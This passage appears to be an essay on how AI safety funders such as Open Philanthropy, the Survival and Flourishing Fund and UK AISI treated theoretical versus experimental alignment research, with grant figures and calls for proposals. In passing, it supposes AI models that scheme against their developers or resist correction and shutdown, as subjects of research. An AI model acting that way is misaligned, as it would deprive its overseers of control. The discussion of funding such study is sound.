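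A strict relevance criterion doesn't explain the increases well either, since the funder never said that it had come to believe in agent foundations. The committee existed to support effective altruist organizations, and its members may have valued MIRI for the people it trained or its influence on the field. MIRI had also grown and had more ways to spend money, including on software engineers. The later grants are therefore good evidence that theorists at MIRI didn't lose their funding for lack of measurable results, but weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about theory.

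### After the 2020 grant

The 2020 grant seems to have been Open Philanthropy's last to MIRI. In 2025, a list of related grants on Open Philanthropy's website included no later grant to MIRI. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 2016 grant, but MIRI announced no later Open Philanthropy grant among its major gifts of 2021 or 2026.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reason for stopping its grants to MIRI. It closed the committee in February 2022, around the time the two-year grant was due to run out, and handed its work to two new teams. It didn't mention MIRI in its notice of the closure. One of the new teams may have judged MIRI by a stricter standard, or MIRI may not have asked for more money. MIRI had received about $20 million from two cryptocurrency donors in 2021 and was already cutting back its research.

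The end of the grants probably did not cause the decline of theory at MIRI. Soares declared MIRI's main new project a failure in December 2020, when Open Philanthropy's largest grant still had about a year left.

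## What calls for proposals and funding bars asked for

Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI let MIRI choose its own research. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy tried a different method, a public call for proposals that named the research it wanted. A funder that requires checkable results has good reason to tell applicants, so these calls are a good place to look for a written measurability requirement. They are weaker evidence of how staff treated the applications they received.

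### Deep learning only

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) offered up to $1 million over up to two years. Anyone could apply, whether from a university, a company or independently, but the project had to work with deep learning systems (large neural networks). It also had to fit one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, getting better human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge, interpretability, and making AI systems truthful and honest.

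Applicants had to describe their project in two to five pages and outline the steps, "including any experiments", though the funder expected many details to be uncertain. They also had to say what the world would learn if the project went well, and how that would lower the risk from AI. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

That is a good deal of paperwork, but it doesn't require measurable results. A theorist can fill three pages with what she tried and why it failed, and she can describe what a project might teach as well with a proof as with a dataset. Open Philanthropy also said it wouldn't renew the grants, although it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones. Somebody like Wentworth's Alice could therefore have worked for two years without facing a renewal decision. She would probably still have needed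 results to show by the end to be invited to apply for a larger grant.

The requirement that proposals be about deep learning kept theorists out. Logical induction has nothing to do with deep learning, so a proposal to extend it didn't qualify, no matter how easily a reviewer could check the proofs. MIRI's search for alternatives to gradient descent probably didn't qualify either, although it involved a lot of software and experiments.

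It was less clear whether the theory of neural networks qualified. The direction on honesty was open to work on definitions and concepts, and a mathematician could plausibly have applied under interpretability. Open Philanthropy lists David McAllester, a computer scientist best known for theorems about learning, among the recipients under measuring risks, though his grant may have paid for other work. A call can also describe a subject broadly enough to include pure theory, as UK AISI later did when its Alignment Project funded economists who study rules and incentives.

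The 2021 call included a written relevance criterion. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal explained in the call that they limited its scope because they were focusing on scenarios in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks, and on methods that supervise such systems with human feedback. A footnote said that other approaches might work, including some that use no human feedback.

The people who drafted the four directions had held similar views for years. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists Jacob Steinhardt as a co-author of the direction on measurement. He and Chris Olah, who wrote the direction on interpretability, had both been among the four advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI. Ajeya Cotra helped write the direction on human feedback, which asked for projects much like her sandwiching experiments, such as training a model to explain a field that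 the people giving the feedback don't know. In March 2021 she had written that Open Philanthropy was not seeking applications for such work, but it was seeking them seven months later.

Open Philanthropy had asked for comments on a draft, but *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP* said the funder was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage. A theorist's comments could therefore have improved the draft's wording but probably not its scope.

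A proposal that didn't fit the call could still be funded in other ways, as ARC's general support in 2022 shows. But an unknown theorist would have found the public call much easier to approach, and that call wasn't open to most kinds of theory.

### Measurement as the product

By November 2023, Open Philanthropy was running a second call for proposals, this one for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. It wanted to test agents, meaning language models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can carry out a task in many steps. Each project had to produce a set of tasks and at least one agent's scores on them. Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the call in July 2024 after granting $25 million.

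The funder said that scores on a strong benchmark should reflect an agent's likely effect on the real world, so tasks from actual jobs were better than games. The hardest tasks should take a human expert a few hours or more. Scores should also rise gradually as models improve, because a sudden jump from failure to success gives little warning. As an example of a consequential task, the funder mentioned AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.

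These terms excluded all theorists, but they also excluded most alignment experimenters. Open Philanthropy ruled out proposals to measure models' alignment, values or ethics, and proposals to test whether agents would refuse harmful requests. It also ruled out field trials and expert surveys. A smaller companion call accepted a wider range of research on the effects of language models. Coefficient Giving reports closing that call after $2 million in grants.

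In this case, Open Philanthropy was paying for measurement. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others thought the technology would soon stall, and Open Philanthropy believed that sensible policy depended on who was right. Its decision to fund measurement doesn't show that it thought alignment research consisted only of measurement, and is little evidence of how it valued theory.

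The benchmark call may have hurt theory indirectly by taking up staff time that could have gone to other proposals. It accounted for most of the technical funding that Barnes could classify for 2024, when Open Philanthropy was short of people to evaluate grants. But the same shortage would have delayed interpretability and other experimental work too, and there is no sign that theory waited longest. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy announced another call in this area, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, with grants of up to $5 million for harder benchmarks, better testing methods and outside access to models.

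### Twenty-one areas and a high bar for three

The broadest call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), also came out in early 2025. The funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent a 300-word statement, which the funder hoped to answer within two weeks. Strong applicants then sent a plan and a budget, and for a small grant the funder would probably need only these and a short video call to decide. Single projects would typically last between six months and two years, but existing research organizations could ask for general support.

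Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. It warned that three areas would be held to a high bar and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. Four of the 21 were clearly open to theoretical or conceptual work. A fifth, on toy models for interpretability, covered small networks that researchers can study through experiments or mathematical analysis.

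| Area | Status | Conditions | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Favourite | None listed | Test cases where brute-force sampling can check the estimate |
| Theory of inductive biases | Ordinary | Realistic assumptions; claims checked against real networks | Regular tests in toy models, then language models |
| Toy models for interpretability | Ordinary | A clear phenomenon to explain, or an informative model to take apart | Eventual contact with language models |
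| Conceptual clarity about risks | High bar | Deep knowledge of the debate; a record of clear writing | First-hand experience of the research under discussion |
| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar | A record in a hard field; a case that the problem is tractable | A reasonable cost in computing power |

Theory and conceptual work made up about a fifth of the research areas, one of the eight favourites and two of the three areas with a high bar. These figures count research areas, and Open Philanthropy didn't divide the money equally among them in advance. It also said it might fund research outside the list but would prioritise proposals that fitted it.

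The theoretical favourite is a good example of a problem that experiments can't solve by themselves. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A developer who tests it on a million random inputs has a probability of only

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.1\%$$

of seeing the failure even once. If users then send the model a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day. Researchers hope to calculate such probabilities from the structure of the network instead of waiting for the event. The funder took the problem from a paper by Wu and Hilton, and Jacob Hilton runs ARC, so a theory group's own research question had become one of the funder's favourites. Open Philanthropy said it was especially keen on this area for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

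### A theorem has to be true of real networks

The area explicitly devoted to theory, which covered inductive biases, had the strictest eligibility rule. Researchers had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and verify that real neural networks don't commonly violate their theoretical claims. Inductive biases are the tendencies that lead training to settle on one network out of the many that would fit the data. A good theory of them might predict whether a model will learn to scheme against its developers.

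This condition is the closest any of the calls came to requiring that theory be measurable. An applicant with a correct proof but no experiments could hardly have met it. The experiments had to show that the theorem applied to systems people actually build, so the criterion was relevance, demonstrated through measurement. Deep learning theory can meet such a condition, but much of agent foundations can't, because it describes ideal reasoners and nobody has one to test.

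The funder thought that questions about existing language models were usually better approached by "running thorough experiments than by doing math or theorizing". It made an exception for questions that would require exhaustively searching everything a model might read or write, and it expected theory to become more necessary as models grew more capable and less trustworthy. It also wrote that making superintelligence safe seemed to need "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". It acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be time, because AI progress could slow down or AI assistants could speed up the research.

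Theorists disagree about whether it is fair to ask for contact with experiments. Nora Ammann led PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, until mid-2024. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote that it is hard to tell from theory alone whether it is making progress, and that she had seen many compelling ideas fail for lack of feedback. Another participant, Adam Scholl, had a hard time imagining Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that their work depended on immediate feedback from existing systems. PIBBSS's research director replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't learned from the engineering of their day.

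He is probably right about Carnot, who founded thermodynamics by thinking about steam engines. But the steam engines of 1824 obeyed the same laws as later, better ones. A theorist of superhuman AI has to hope that today's language models likewise obey the same laws as superhuman systems.

### Evaluators who doubt their own judgement

The call listed research on the nature of agency, its closest topic to agent foundations, under conceptual clarity. Open Philanthropy said it might support this work if applicants had a strong record in "philosophically challenging domains", and it preferred that they look for connections with experiments. It described past progress on agency as extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems. It wrote that the whole conceptual area had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and added that "we may lack the expertise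 to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

That last admission is the best support for the theorists' complaint in any of these documents. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the proposals in a field are useful and produce $V$ units of good per dollar, while the rest produce nothing. If an evaluator approves a proportion $a$ of the useful proposals and $b$ of the others, the average value per dollar of what gets through is

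$$\frac{V p a}{p a + (1-p)\, b}$$

Suppose the funding bar is 1, one proposal in ten is useful and worth 5, and the rest are worth nothing. An evaluator who can't tell them apart has $a = b$, so the average is 0.5 and the funder should reject the whole field, including the useful tenth. An evaluator who approves 80% of the useful proposals and 20% of the rest raises the average to about 1.5, which is enough to justify funding. The numbers are invented, but they show how a good theory proposal can fail because nobody on the staff can recognize it, even if the funder thinks theory is relevant and sets no deadline for results. That funder needs a better evaluator rather than more patience about results.

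Open Philanthropy used the same words about its expertise in the third area with a high bar, the design of more transparent AI systems. Applicants in that area had to plan on eventually building a working language model. Open Philanthropy also said that its whole list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and shouldn't be read as a ranking of importance. An experimenter who worked on training AI systems through debate also complained that the call had omitted this kind of research. Another replied that AI companies would probably do it anyway if it made their models more useful.

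The funding conditions for new approaches to superintelligence are harder to reconcile with a demand for quick results. Applicants needed a record of progress in a difficult field "with limited feedback loops", and the funder offered planning grants of three or six months to people who only wanted to work out a proposal. It also asked for "some opportunity for real-world feedback", but its requirement that applicants had made progress with limited feedback suggests it was willing to wait for results.

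Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the funder's reason for the call. Chief executive Alexander Berger writes that in early 2025 the organization saw that better AI was making experimental safety work more tractable. It concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than promising research programmes, and it more than tripled its technical safety grants in a year. Berger wrote this a year afterwards, and organizations tend to remember successful decisions as well-reasoned. Still, he attributes the change to language models, as the rival explanation does.

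Berger also recalls that the field was tiny in its early years and nobody was sure what would work, so the funder gave grantees a lot of freedom to explore. MATS, for example, got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project for some people connected with Stanford and had no permanent full-time staff. A theorist could do well under that arrangement without persuading anyone that theory was the right approach. But a funder that lists 21 research areas has to decide how much theory it wants to fund.

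### Below the bar, for whatever reason

Two outside observers described Open Philanthropy's practice in 2024, before the broad call came out. One was Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who had just been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, which he published that December, lists kinds of work that Open Philanthropy was not funding. One entry covers organizations it had judged below its bar "for whatever reason (e.g. most agent foundations work)".

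Todd is well placed to describe the outcome, but his phrase "for whatever reason" suggests that he wasn't trying to explain it. He added that Open Philanthropy could be wrong and that some of this work might still deserve support.

Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and he estimated that many of the organizations it wouldn't support could reach only about a quarter of the total. He thought these organizations had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. If so, a theory group in this position had to promise up to three times as much good per dollar as an experimental group that Open Philanthropy was happy to fund. One funder's judgement can therefore make theory much harder to fund even when other funders like it.

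Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, observed that large funders had moved away from both interpretability and agent foundations, which doesn't fit a simple turn from theory to experiments. His distinction between basic and applied research fits better. He classed interpretability, agent foundations and evaluations as basic research, and work such as overseeing and controlling AI systems as applied. He wrote that funders had turned to applied research, or to basic research that was useful for policy, such as evaluations.

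On Kidd's account, funders wanted work with a foreseeable practical use. This differs from wanting checkable results, because an interpretability paper can contain many careful measurements that nobody has found a use for. The 2025 call partly supports this account. Seven of its 21 areas concerned the inner workings of models, so the funder was still interested in interpretability, but the only one of the seven it favoured was applying such methods to realistic tasks.

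Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 because he thought it supported speculative research that large funders neglected, though he admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate such research. He worried that the programme was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, which might bring in more money. If that was why it drifted, researchers were anticipating what funders wanted. Ammann gave a different reason. After two years, she was unhappy with the programme's concrete results and had come to believe that theory needed experiments to guide it. Both may be right, since the financial incentive could have existed without being her motive.

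### Good Ventures and its reputation

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It didn't publish a full list. Todd wrote that it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, causes such as the possible sentience of AI systems, outreach to high school students, and the community around LessWrong, in which he included MIRI. He stressed that these categories were his own.

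Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone runs LessWrong and was among those affected, blames a fear of bad publicity. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Aceso Under Glass' introduction to a podcast interview with him, reports that he believes Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. By this account, a project's risk to Good Ventures' image had to be obviously low, because the staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions. The interviewers invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead.

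Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to deal with. Berger said at the time that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on this limited capacity. In a long exchange with Habryka and others, Moskovitz accepted that some grants harmed his reputation and the wider movement, but he called "PR risk" too narrow a description of his concerns, which also included stress, attention and political influence. He said he no longer trusted the process because he had disagreed with the results of too many grants. He also objected to what he saw as the LessWrong community's willingness to accommodate fringe opinions.

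The two accounts overlap a good deal. When a donor finds a grant exhausting to defend, it is often because someone is attacking it. But Moskovitz was also describing grants he didn't believe in, and a donor who declines those isn't acting out of fear.

No theorist is known to have lost a grant because of any of this. MIRI is the obvious candidate, but its agent foundations team had left by the end of June 2024, and Open Philanthropy's last known grant to MIRI was in 2020. Moskovitz's later gift of $10 million also makes it hard to believe that he had permanently ruled out funding MIRI. Todd listed agent foundations as work below Open Philanthropy's bar, separately from the areas Good Ventures had left. When Good Ventures reopened some areas in October 2025, it named AI sentience and right-of-centre policy, among others, but didn't mention theory.

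Theorists could still have lost funding without any record of it. Staff who expect a donor to object may never propose a grant, and many theorists publish and discuss their work on LessWrong. If Habryka is right that a project had to be obviously harmless, an obscure one by an eccentric author would have been at a disadvantage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's withdrawal of its recommendation for Wentworth shows that a theorist's reputation can cost him money, but that was another funder, two years later. A change in 2023 or 2024 also came too late to explain why most of the field had already turned to experiments.

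### The reasons in writing

The documents support relevance better than the other three reasons a funder might have for rejecting theory. Open Philanthropy restricted its 2021 call to work on the kind of AI it expected people to build, and in 2025 it asked theorists to show that their theorems held for real networks. The 2021 call appeared more than a year after GPT-3, when Open Philanthropy could reasonably think it knew what advanced AI would look like.

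By 2025 the funder was asking for a strong record in the areas closest to agent foundations and admitting that its staff might not recognize a good idea there. This is hardest on newcomers, who have neither a record nor a reviewer to vouch for them, and a newcomer would be right to think they lost a grant because theory is hard to judge. But difficulty in choosing among proposals is different from a requirement that results be measurable. Only the benchmark call told every applicant what checkable product to deliver, and it was closed to most experimenters as well.

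The calls don't show how staff handled any particular theory proposal, and Open Philanthropy doesn't publish its rejections. An evaluator who privately wanted quick results could have given relevance as the reason for every rejection.

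## What funders with other rules paid for

Open Philanthropy's calls asked applicants to work on deep learning and, by 2025, asked theorists to check their claims against real networks. Other funders set no such conditions. They saw the same language models improve and faced the same competition from AI companies, so comparing their grants with Open Philanthropy's is the closest thing to an experiment on grant criteria. If a measurability requirement caused the shift to experiments, funders without one should have kept paying for theory while Open Philanthropy moved away from it.

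### How one enthusiast can pay a theorist

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the largest funder that seems to have no such requirement. Its outside recommenders discuss and revise their estimates of each project's value. In the version that SFF (2023) describes, software then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating money to the project each one values most at that point.

Suppose one of six recommenders thinks a theorist's first $100,000 would do 10 units of good per dollar, and the other five think it would do none. A committee that averaged the scores would get 1.7 and prefer a project that everybody rates at 3. Under SFF's procedure, the recommender who favors the theorist can direct money to the theorist if Jaan Tallinn gives that recommender control of enough of the budget.

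Speculation Grants are quick and need only one person's approval. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already won one of $235,000 when the full round of 2025 recommended $85,000 for it, and under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules it kept the larger sum. Theorists depended on Speculation Grants more than most grantees did. The grants covered 37% of that year's recommendations for clearly theoretical researchers, compared with about a fifth for the whole round.

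### SFF's theory grants by year

The table sorts SFF's technical grants by the recipient's main work, as before. Its first two rows cover one round each.

| Year | Theory | Mixed or disputed | Experiments and evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0 | $0.32 million | $0 |
| 2020 | $0.54 million | $1.17 million | $0 |
| 2021 | $0 | $1.85 million | $1.00 million |
| 2022 | $2.18 million | $2.29 million | $2.38 million |
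| 2023 | $1.08 million | $2.08 million | $9.76 million |
| 2024 | $0.30 million | $0.69 million | $1.56 million |
| 2025 | $1.67 million | $1.20 million | $2.70 million |

The figures are rough minimums, because many recipients' work is unclear. They leave out, for example, $170,000 for "technical alignment impossibility proofs" in 2022.

In 2019, the mixed money went to two small research groups, the Topos Institute and the Median Group, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). Topos also received money in each of the next six years, about $2.5 million in all. In 2020, Tallinn gave $543,000 to MIRI and $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020).

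Neither *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) nor *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a grant for MIRI's own research. By then MIRI had other large donors and was cutting back its research. The largest mixed grant of 2021 was $898,000 for Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2022 gave $1.27 million to the experimenters at Redwood Research and $400,000 to ALTER, which later housed Vanessa Kosoy's team (Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022)). The second round's largest grant, $2.18 million, went to Paul Christiano's group ARC. Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*, was one of that round's six recommenders, according to *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022).

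The strongest evidence that grant criteria moved funding away from theory comes from 2022. Stephen McAleese estimates that SFF spent about $7 million on AI safety that year, so its grant to ARC was roughly 31% of the total. Open Philanthropy's funding for ARC was about 2% of its AI safety spending. Both funders supported ARC, so SFF wasn't simply filling a gap left by Open Philanthropy. But the difference depends on one recipient, and some of the money may have paid for ARC's evaluations rather than theory.

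The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round, in the first half of 2023, favored experimental work instead. Its largest grant was $3.2 million for ARC's evaluation team, according to the *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). FAR.AI received $3.1 million and Redwood $1.1 million, while no clearly theoretical group received anything. The recommenders who agreed to be named were the mathematician Olle Häggström, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Steve Omohundro, who is known for theoretical arguments about the goals AI systems would have. They can't have been following Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, which came out later that year.

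Theorists did better in the second half of 2023, when SFF combined its results with those of Lightspeed Grants, a faster programme that Tallinn also funded. Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, was to receive $713,000, James Payor $266,000 and Jha Agent Foundations Research $100,400. But over the whole year, experiments and evaluations received about nine times as much as theory.

SFF's record weakens the argument that grant criteria caused the shift from theory to experiments. Its rules suited theorists well, and it kept paying some of them. But it moved heavily into experiments and evaluations at about the same time as the other funders, even though it is not known to have required checkable results. Looser rules seem to have helped some theorists keep their salaries, but they didn't stop theory's share of the money from falling.

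### Former MIRI theorists in 2025

After MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024, several former members needed a new organization. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to SFF on the researchers' behalf. It received $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design, together enough to pay one researcher $100,000 a year for about two and a half years. AFFINE's supporters thought this was relatively little, and theorists mostly kept applying separately.

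Theorists who applied under their own names did better. SFF recommended $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's programme, $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for Payor. Kosoy's group CORAL received $140,000. The recommenders may have found it easier to support an individual than a network without a shared agenda.

In 2024, Eisenstat's whole grant of $103,000 came from the Freedom Track, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three panels of recommenders. The Main Track gave him nothing that year, but in 2025, with different members, it gave him $251,000. Its members then included Nate Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. The public list doesn't show what each recommender favoured, so Soares and Bourgon's influence is unclear, but changing the recommenders can apparently make a large difference even when the rules stay the same.

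In 2025, SFF's funding for theory didn't depend on a few enthusiastic recommenders. SFF's software includes a simulated recommender that uses the average of all the recommenders' estimates. It allocated 9.6% of its $3.58 million to the researchers whose work was clearly theoretical, about twice their share of the whole round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) also calculated how it would have distributed an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, in a list called *Further Funding Opportunities*. The list names receiving charities more often than projects. Judging by the charities and the alphabetical order, the extra $15 million would have given AFFINE about $20,000, and Payor and Wentworth about $40,000 each. METR would have received $1.2 million, and Topos $260,000.

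A shortage of money at SFF therefore did not hold these theorists back. They may have already received most of what they asked for, since one person with a laptop can use only so much money. Or the recommenders may have thought that more money for theory would do less good than money for METR. In either case, more generous funding on the same terms would not have brought theory close to half of the field.

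### Small grants from working researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported theorists at an earlier stage. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists $50,000 for MIRI, $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan to formalize the complexity of perception, and $30,000 for Alex Turner. Turner was working on a thesis about "Limited Agent Foundations", the study of AI systems that pursue their goals mildly and accept correction. These three grants made up 13% of the $875,150 the fund distributed in that round.

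Seventeen months later, the fund gave Turner, a theorist, another $30,000, this time to study when and why proposed AI designs would seek power over their environment (EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020)).

Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were long enough for slow work. It paid Vanessa Kosoy a salary for two years, so she faced several fewer reviews than a theorist on six-month grants would. In 2021 it gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research, to help him move from theoretical computer science into AI. The fund notes that he had finished a doctorate on distributed computing and was already working with Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, but he couldn't yet offer years of alignment results.

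These cases show that the fund's managers were willing to back theory without quick or certain results, but not how many similar applicants they refused. The fund has published examples of applications it narrowly rejected, but because they are anonymized, readers can't find out whether another funder paid for the work or whether it succeeded.

In April 2019 it also named two grants, both unrelated to alignment theory, that its managers had recommended but the Centre for Effective Altruism had not approved. One was to prevent burnout among people working on catastrophic risks. The other was to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, to winners of mathematics competitions.

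### A government programme with written criteria

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project published its criteria, unlike most private funders. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60.

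Two of the five criteria, feasibility and actionability, come close to requiring measurability, though none does so outright. Assessors judge feasibility by what a project is likely to deliver, and actionability by whether anyone could use the results. A proposal to spend three years finding out what would count as a solution would probably do badly on both.

The programme still funded theory. AISI says its projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but it doesn't break them down by method, and even a mathematics project can include experiments. Its three featured projects show how hard it is to separate theory from experimental work.

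In a mainly theoretical project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI. They ask, for example, how a system's behaviour should change when its designers can choose what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study a training method that is meant to reach solutions with known probabilities, so that developers can better predict what kind of network they will get. Their project combines theory and experiment, since they start from mathematics but will test the method at scale. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is doing mostly engineering and experiments to build an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

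If the other 57 projects had the same mix as these three, between 20 and 40 of the 60 would count as theory. But AISI chose the three to show the range of the portfolio, so the true number could be much lower. If the programme's £27 million were divided equally, each project would receive at most £450,000. At that amount, even four theoretical projects would receive £1.8 million, more than all the clearly theoretical researchers received from SFF in 2025.

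The Alignment Project is therefore evidence that practical-sounding criteria need not exclude theory. It is less reassuring for theorists without a university post, who may lack the decades of work that Bergemann and Morris can cite when a reviewer asks about the team's capability.

### New money in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund began to decline before it closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, it made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, but the fund's public database shows only 20 in 2025. An independent theorist seeking a first small grant there in 2025 therefore had far less chance of getting one, whatever the managers thought of theory. When the fund closed, it planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other projects, and to give $0.9 million to its successor.

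Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new programme modelled on SFF's procedure. Its 15 confirmed evaluators include Soares, Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*. It expected to grant about $45 million in its first round but had not published a list of recipients by November 1. If theory received only a small share, it probably wouldn't be because the evaluators couldn't recognize good work, since so many of them have worked on agent foundations.

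The Corrigibility Research Fund is a smaller test. Corrigibility means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, and researchers can study it with mathematics or with experiments. In its first round, the fund awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. The success rate was below 8%, about the same as the Alignment Project's. Many people were evidently willing to work on a problem that theorists had raised, although some may have adapted other projects to fit the call. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for finished work. A theorist can win a prize without promising results in advance, but she must be able to afford to do the research before anyone pays for it.

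ILIAD, the group behind the theory conference, also funds foundational research and accepts applicants outside universities. It doesn't publish the size of its grants.

Two $10 million gifts could easily mislead someone adding up theory funding. The first, from Dustin Moskovitz to MIRI, shouldn't count as support for theory because it came after MIRI had turned to policy and communications.

The gift is still evidence about measurability, because it is much harder to check within a year or two whether MIRI's campaign has made a halt to AI development more likely than it is to check a proof. Moskovitz was evidently willing to pay for work with very uncertain results if he thought it important enough, at least when he gave the money himself.

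The second $10 million is from Coefficient Giving, for Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematicians in AI safety. The grant is about six times what SFF gave clearly theoretical researchers in 2025. If the mathematicians mostly prove theorems, it will be one of the field's largest theory grants so far. But they may end up running experiments, as many mathematicians who joined AI safety before them have.

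Even if the institute's $10 million all goes to theory, theory will remain a small part of Coefficient Giving's spending. The $10 million is 1% of the $1 billion that the funder plans to allocate to catastrophic risks in 2026. The funder is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

SFF became less like the funder that theorists had relied on. Its main round grew to $63.1 million, including $29.0 million from Moskovitz, a second funder. The company that runs the process declined to pass on some grants that evaluators had recommended, and it consulted outside organizations, which had no veto, on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. One enthusiastic recommender was no longer always enough to secure a grant, as Wentworth found when SFF withdrew his.

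### Why the comparison is weak

A funder much larger than SFF could have been as keen on theory and still have spent a smaller share on it, because it might not have found enough theorists to fund. About $29 million of SFF's money went to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Researchers whose work was clearly theoretical received nearly 6% of that. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund made $324.3 million in grants the same year. To match SFF's share, it would have needed to spend about $19 million on theory, enough for more than 90 theorists at $200,000 each. McAleese's count of the field found 12 theorists at agent foundations groups and ARC.

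Applicants also choose where to apply. If theorists submit a proportion $q$ of a funder's proposals, and the funder accepts a proportion $a$ of theirs and $e$ of everyone else's, theory's share of the grants is

$$s = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,e}$$

Suppose theorists submit 10% of the proposals to a funder that treats all applicants alike, so they receive 10% of its grants. At a second funder, they submit 30% of the proposals but are half as likely as other applicants to be funded, so they receive about 18% of its grants. The second funder looks more generous to theorists even though it is biased against them.

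SFF and LTFF probably drew different applicants. Theorists had good reason to apply to SFF, whose recommenders sometimes included their former colleagues. By 2024, more than two thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort were applying to LTFF, and most of them did experimental work. LTFF's grants would therefore have become more experimental even if its managers' tastes had stayed the same.

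The funders were also not independent of one another. SFF gave LTFF $675,000 in the first half of 2021 and $1.4 million in the second. Asya Bergal wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* that she expected the fund to rely mainly on larger funders from then on. Bergal had also helped write Open Philanthropy's 2021 deep learning call. Oliver Habryka helped manage LTFF and was a recommender in several of SFF's early rounds. When a few people advise several funders, similar grants may reflect the same people's opinions more than separate judgements.

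Funders also respond to each other's grants. In 2023, SFF included the Lightspeed results in its own calculation to avoid paying twice for the same work. A theorist who did well in Lightspeed could therefore receive less from SFF, even if nobody thought less of the research.

The biggest gap in the evidence is information about rejected proposals. SFF lists only the projects it recommends, so a theorist who fails to get even a Speculation Grant doesn't appear anywhere. The Alignment Project reports that it turned down more than 700 proposals but doesn't say how many were theoretical or which of the five criteria they failed. SFF lets recommenders publish their estimates if they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy. Those estimates could show how highly a recommender rated the theorists who got nothing, and whether she doubted that their work could succeed or that it would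 matter if it did.
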